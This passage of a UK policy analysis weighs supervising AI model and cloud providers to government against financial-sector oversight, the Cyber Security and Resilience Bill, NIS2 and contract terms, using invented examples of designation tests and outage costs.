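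| Supervisor | Regulators separate from the banks | The Cabinet Office, which is also a customer | A decision to set up a team, a law to make it independent |
| Information powers | Demands for documents, site visits and expert reviews | Whatever each contract allows | A contract for direct suppliers, a law for the companies behind them |
| Testing | Impact tolerances and joint exercises | No published exercise on losing an AI provider | A decision, and a contract if the provider is to take part |
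| Incident reports | UK providers report to regulators and customers | Status pages and contract terms | A contract or a law |
| Exit duties | A tested exit plan for important contracts | Resolution plans for some critical contracts, and continuity plans that departments rarely publish | A decision, and a contract for the notice period |
| Sanctions | Binding orders, public criticism and bans (UK) | Withholding payment or ending the contract | A law |

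The register should come first because the other rules depend on it. It would combine the departments' dependency maps, and the Cabinet Office could require it on the same terms as the Sourcing Playbook. At half a day per tool, a department with 50 AI tools would need about five weeks of one official's time. Councils and police forces do much of their own buying, so including them might require a law or a condition on their funding.

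Ministers could also tell departments to set impact tolerances and to write and rehearse exit plans. Ministers would have to fund this, because an agency that must be able to switch models within a day has to pay for the second model all year.

Contracts can add duties for the companies that sign them, such as giving notice before retiring a model, but they work less well further down the supply chain. For Work Hub, DWP could ask Amazon to pass a term on to Anthropic, but it might have no right to question Anthropic directly. Even direct suppliers can be hard to examine. According to The Next Web's *Britain's public sector runs on US cloud* (2026), their gateways can be a "black box" to a customer's own IT staff. A law could let a supervisor question every company in the chain.

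The government's powers fall furthest short of the financial regulators' on sanctions. The Cabinet Office could withhold £10 million from Capita only after the pension service had gone wrong, whereas the financial regulators can order a designated cloud company to fix a weakness before it causes any harm.

### A designation test for public functions

The numerical test in EU finance is whether a supplier supports important work at 10% or more of the firms in a category. That makes sense when there are thousands of banks, but Britain has only one Department for Work and Pensions, so a supplier with a single public customer could threaten a service that millions of people use.

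A better test for government would compare how long each function can last without its model with how long it needs to switch. This invented example counts working days:

| Function | Model provider | Days until the tolerance | Days to switch | Would losing the provider break the tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit claims | A | 3 | 15 | Yes |
| Visa decisions | A | 8 | 10 | Yes |
| Tax letters | A | 20 | 15 | No |
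| Press releases | A | No limit | 15 | No |
| Student loan payments | B | 4 | 1 | No |

If the government designated any provider whose loss would break the tolerance of a core function, provider A would qualify because of its role in benefits and visas. The press office's use of the model would make no difference, however much the office spent. If the benefits and visa offices each prepared a substitute that they could start within a day, provider A would no longer qualify, even if its sales hadn't changed. That would be right because the danger would have fallen. However, departments could game the rule by promising unrealistically fast switches, so only switching times measured in real tests should count.

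Lord Ravensdale proposed a stricter approach in an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, recorded in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). Regulators would have to consider how many essential services rely on a supplier and how easily they could replace it. They couldn't designate a supplier solely because it served one operator or one public authority. Written evidence to UK Parliament also argued for reserving designation for suppliers that matter to the whole system. This would stop regulators from designating every company that a single hospital needs, but it could also exclude a provider on which all benefit claims depended.

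### Where the comparison with finance breaks down

A government supervisor could be too lenient with an AI provider because a minister who criticises the company behind a benefits system may need its help soon after. Ministers were too lenient with Carillion when they accepted its argument against giving it the highest risk rating. The Bank of England, by contrast, can criticise a bank's cloud supplier without putting its own policies at risk.

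A government could also use its supervisory powers to win a commercial dispute. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused its contract terms. The American designation excludes a supplier, whereas designation in British finance brings one under oversight, but a government could threaten to use either power in a negotiation. A British supervisor should therefore be independent of the departments that buy AI and publish the reasons for its decisions where security allows, and suppliers should be able to appeal to a tribunal.

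An independent supervisor is of little use without expertise. Toh and Mullins argue in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (2026) that the US military has limited capacity to oversee AI because it mostly rents it. For example, Palantir owns the Maven targeting platform, although taxpayers paid for its development. They want the government to rebuild its ability to develop and maintain key parts of its AI infrastructure, especially data systems, while still buying commercial products. They accept that this would cost more at first. A supervisor would need some of the same skills, because officials who have never run a model will struggle to judge a provider's explanation of why one failed.

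Public services also lack competitors. If one bank's systems fail for a month, its customers can open accounts elsewhere, but people who claim benefits from the DWP can't apply to another department. The fallback therefore has to be inside the department or under its control. The lack of competitors also makes a ban on the provider an even weaker threat than in finance, since the ban could stop the only organisation that delivers the service.

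The hardest limit is that a foreign provider must obey its own government. If Washington orders a provider to cut off foreigners, as it did in June 2026, and a British supervisor orders it to keep serving the benefits agency, the provider has to disobey one of them. An American company with most of its staff and equipment in the United States will almost certainly obey Washington, and a larger British fine is unlikely to change that. The British supervisor could still require the provider to tell customers about the order as soon as it lawfully can, and require departments to prepare a substitute that the same order wouldn't affect.

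### Britain's cyber-security bill

Parliament is close to passing a law on critical suppliers outside finance. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) updates the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018, which set security duties for energy, health, transport, drinking water, digital infrastructure and some digital services. As introduced, the bill extends the regulations to data centres, managed service providers (companies that run or support customers' IT) and companies that control large electricity loads. It also lets regulators designate critical suppliers.

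The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The law firm Slaughter and May expected it to become law in early 2027, with compliance deadlines probably in 2028.

According to the UK government's *Designating critical suppliers*, a regulator can designate a company only if:

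- it supplies goods or services directly to an organisation that the same regulator oversees
- it relies on network and information systems to do so
- an incident affecting those systems could disrupt essential, digital or managed services
- the disruption would probably have a significant impact on the economy or daily life in at least part of the UK.

The regulator must also consider whether customers could realistically buy from someone else, and whether other rules already deal with the risk. A designated supplier can appeal to a tribunal. Regulators will be able to inspect and fine it, but later regulations will set its duties.

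The government's main example is the June 2024 cyber-attack on Synnovis, which runs laboratory tests for London hospitals. The attack disrupted more than 11,000 appointments and operations and cost the company an estimated £32.7 million. Synnovis fits the test well because it supplied hospitals directly and they couldn't quickly replace it.

The companies behind a benefits tool fit the rules for critical suppliers much less well. Paying benefits isn't one of the sectors in the NIS rules, so a company doesn't qualify by supplying DWP. The rules for digital services already cover Amazon's cloud service, so a regulator can't also designate Amazon as a critical supplier for it. Anthropic might qualify because it supplies Amazon, but the regulator would have to find that an incident on Anthropic's systems could disrupt Amazon's service badly enough to affect the country. That is doubtful because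 the model runs in Amazon's data centres. An American order to withdraw the model would probably not count as an incident, because no system would have failed.

The government also intends to exclude public sector organisations from designation as critical suppliers, subject to consultation. A state-run service that many departments rely on, such as GOV.UK One Login, could therefore remain undesignated even if its failure stopped as many services as the Korean data-centre fire did.

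Ministers prefer to protect the public sector's own security through a plan rather than a law. The minister Kanishka Narayan told MPs in January that the Government Cyber Action Plan would hold departments accountable and had £210 million of funding, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate* (2026). Narayan also said the bill drew partly on the approach of Britain's financial regulators, but it covers hospitals and power companies rather than government departments.

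### How the bill treats AI

When the bill reached the Lords, the Conservative peer the Earl of Effingham objected that AI did not appear to feature in it, according to Westminster Brief. Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones then tabled an amendment to add "an AI product or service" to the digital services the bill covers. They wanted to find out whether the wording already included large language models.

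The government has mostly concentrated on attacks and dangerous uses of AI. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that in September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that an amendment of 19 October would help the government learn how AI cyber-security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with details to follow in later regulations. Neither measure would keep a benefits office running if its AI model became unavailable.

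Another proposal could itself cut off a supplier. In August the government sought powers to order companies in critical sectors to stop using or remove a particular vendor's products. Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, reported that the public notice would have to name the company receiving the order but not the vendor. A department whose integrator received such an order might lose its tool at short notice, and another department using the same vendor might not learn of the order in time to prepare. Ministers may sometimes need to use such a power quickly, but they should first check a register to see which public functions the order would stop.

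MPs also considered requiring the government to publish a *digital sovereignty strategy*, a plan to reduce the risks of relying on foreign technology. They rejected the proposal by 255 votes to 77 on 16 June, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). By then, Fable 5 had been unavailable for four days. Kidron later proposed a version in the Lords that would also measure how concentrated Britain's digital infrastructure is and how much it depends on foreign states.

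### When customers would hear about a fault

The bill requires regulated companies to report a serious incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it and to send a fuller report within 72 hours. Digital service providers, managed service providers and data centre operators must then identify the customers likely to be harmed and tell them what happened. The bill covers some incidents that have not yet disrupted a service, whereas the final British rules for critical third parties in finance leave those to annual self-assessments.

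The customer notice adds little in an outage, because the hypothetical benefits agency would see that its model had stopped. The notice is much more useful for a silent fault, if the fault counts as an incident and the rules cover the provider. Suppose a provider discovers at once that its model has begun leaving income out of some summaries, but takes three working days to tell the agency. Rechecking the claims from those days would delay about 29,000 claims, not far below the agency's limit.

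Baroness Harding proposed making companies tell customers within 24 hours of learning of an incident. In the same example, this would cut delayed claims to fewer than 10,000. A department can ask for 24-hour notice in its next contract without waiting for Parliament.

### Objections to designating suppliers

Members of the Commons committee that examined the bill doubted that regulators could choose the right suppliers. According to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 12* (2026), the Conservative MP Ben Spencer said a hospital would stop functioning without its cleaners, porters or taxis, so almost any supplier could meet the impact test. Spencer also asked how a regulator could judge whether another local taxi firm could transport a patient who needed oxygen.

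Whether a substitute would work is easier to test for AI models, because a regulator could run the same past claims through several of them. The regulator would also have to check that the substitute had enough spare capacity.

Spencer also noted that the bill covers only direct suppliers, and asked whether regulators should look further down the supply chain. This limit is a bigger problem for AI, because an integrator and a cloud host often sit between the public body and the model provider.

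A different amendment would have limited concentration directly by stopping a managed service provider from taking on more customers than a "critical risk threshold", according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting)* (2026). A cap would reduce the number of services that fail together, but if provider A failed when provider B was already at its limit, departments couldn't lawfully switch to B. Any cap would need an exception for emergencies, which would help only if provider B had spare capacity.

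### What the EU does differently

The EU's NIS2 directive, which replaced the rules on which Britain based its 2018 regulations, covers central government bodies as well as companies. Both must manage risks from their direct suppliers and report significant incidents, although countries can exempt work such as defence and policing. NIS2 also allows EU authorities to jointly assess the risks of a critical supply chain. It covers more of the suppliers' customers than the British bill does, but it doesn't create a DORA-style overseer for the companies that supply governments.

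EU countries had until October 2024 to put NIS2 into national law, and some were late or did it badly. Jen Ellis, a fellow at the defence think tank RUSI, told MPs that the EU had tried to specify its requirements closely, while Britain seemed to be leaving more to individual regulators. Ellis warned that companies answering to more than one regulator might find the British system confusing. A model provider that served hospitals, power companies and airports could be one of those companies.

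The EU has also advanced a technology sovereignty package that would restrict the use of American cloud services for sensitive government data, according to The Next Web. The restrictions would reduce exposure to American orders and to the US CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities obtain data that US-owned companies hold abroad. But they wouldn't by themselves reduce concentration, because if every ministry moved to the same European host, one fault could still stop them all.

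### Four ways to organise oversight

| Design | Who has proposed something similar | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the UK financial regime | The Commons Treasury Committee, but only for AI providers to finance | Experienced regulators and working rules | The law protects the financial system, not public services |
| Designate AI providers under cyber-security law | The government for critical suppliers; Kidron and Clement-Jones for AI services | A bill is already close to passing | Departments are mostly outside it, and it focuses on incidents in computer systems |
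| Create one supervisor across government | Clement-Jones, Lord Birt and Lord Londesborough, for cyber-security | One body could see shared dependence | It would need a new law and scarce experts |
| Rely on contract terms | The White House budget office, for US agencies | Departments could start with their next contracts | Contracts don't give anyone a view of all departments |

Extending the financial regime to AI providers in government would take more than adding names to the Treasury's list. The UK government points out that the law doesn't limit the number of designations, but a company qualifies only if disruption to its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. A month without benefit decisions would be very serious but would not meet that test. Departments would benefit if a cloud host fixed a weakness that affected both them and the banks,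 but they couldn't rely on this because the regulators would have no duty to look for weaknesses that affected only public services.

The Lords proposals for a single supervisor are closer to what departments need. Clement-Jones, Birt and Londesborough proposed an Office for Cyber Resilience to replace the 12 regulators that now enforce the NIS rules. Under Birt's version, the office would also choose companies and public bodies for annual independent audits. Clement-Jones separately proposed letting the AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing body, set standards for certain frontier models and inspect them. The institute could also restrict a model that put essential systems at serious risk.

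These proposals concern cyber-security, so a supervisor for AI suppliers would need a wider remit, covering withdrawals, price changes and mistakes as well as hacks and outages. Narayan defends having 12 regulators because different sectors use different technology and face different risks. That is a good reason to let health regulators decide how long a hospital can wait for test results, but a weaker one for having several regulators separately ask the same model provider how it tests updates.

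Contract terms are the fastest option, and they would be stronger if the Cabinet Office wrote one standard set for every department. The set could include six months' notice before a model retires, notice of serious faults within 24 hours, and permission to share the contract's continuity terms with other departments. That permission would be a small burden on providers, and without it a register might be unable to show whether several departments had bought the same spare capacity.

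### Voluntary audits in the United States

AI companies have also made promises to the American government. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadlines implement a voluntary accord that President Trump signed in September.

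The reported commitments concern safety inside the companies and don't include measures to keep public services running, such as notice before a company withdraws a model, spare capacity for emergencies or help for customers who need to leave. The January standards could help if they cover how companies test and announce changes to their models. But a British department has no evident right to see the auditors' findings, and an audit would not stop the US government from ordering another suspension.

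### The argument for a new law

The case for direct legal oversight of AI providers to government rests on four premises:

1. The failure of a provider would stop core public functions.
2. Single departments can't see or reduce the risk that they share.
3. The government can compel a provider to do something useful.
4. The benefit would exceed the cost.

No core public function in Britain is publicly known to depend on an outside model in this way, which is the obvious objection to the first premise. Supporters of a law can reply that dependence may grow faster than Parliament can act, since an agency becomes more dependent just by cutting staff. That is a good reason to start a register now, but not yet a reason to designate any provider. If the register showed that losing one provider would push a core function past its tolerance, the first premise would be true for that provider.

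The second premise is the strongest of the four. Departments don't need to see the shared risk if each has a tested fallback that relies on manual work or on models on its own machines. But if ten departments choose the same second provider, each can pass its own test even though the provider has capacity for only three of them. The Conservative MP Alison Griffiths made a similar point about industrial control equipment, which may fail in several sectors at once even if every operator has followed the rules.

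The third premise is only partly true. A British law couldn't make an American company defy Washington, and a model provider that disliked the rules could stop selling to British departments. But such a law could make cloud companies with large British businesses answer questions, join tests and report faults. Those companies are easier to regulate than a model provider with few British assets, and they already accept oversight for their work with banks.

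The government could get some of the same results as these rules by bargaining as a large customer. Britain has little bargaining power over model providers, but more over the big cloud companies and their resellers, which earn billions of pounds a year from the public sector. Departments that negotiated together could probably get better notice periods and exit help from them. In the wider market, bargaining has already produced voluntary commitments, accepted by the competition regulator, on the cost of moving data and on making services work together. But such agreements last only as long as the contract or the company's goodwill, and a supplier may refuse to reveal weaknesses to a customer that could use them to demand a discount.

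One objection to the fourth premise is that the cost of oversight is unknown. The Conservative MP Lincoln Jopp complained that the government could not estimate, in its impact assessment for the cyber-security bill, how many small companies would become critical suppliers or what their security duties would cost. The other objection is that oversight could entrench the largest providers. Financial firms feared that designation would attract customers, while Spencer feared that its costs would make a supplier less competitive. Both could happen in the same market. A large provider can advertise its designation and spread the cost over many customers, but a small one may lose a contract if it raises its price. The government could limit this by designating companies only when a core function depends on them, matching their duties to that function, and telling departments not to treat designation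 as a mark of quality.

An invented example shows which kind of oversight is most likely to be worth its cost. Ten agencies like the benefits agency use the same model and lose access to it for 18 days. The loss, including overtime and £50 of harm for each late claim, is about £83 million without standby models and £15 million if all ten standbys work. If the standbys all rely on one provider that has promised the same spare capacity to all ten agencies, the loss could approach £83 million again.

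A full supervisor costing £10 million a year could find that double promise and have it corrected, saving up to £68 million. That saving alone would justify the cost if such a withdrawal happened at least once every seven years or so. But a small team with a register and access to the contracts could make the same check without a new law for perhaps £1 million a year, which would be worthwhile even if the withdrawal happened only once in 68 years. The extra £9 million for a full supervisor would have to pay for things that only legal powers can achieve, such as making a cloud host repair a weakness it has refused to fix.
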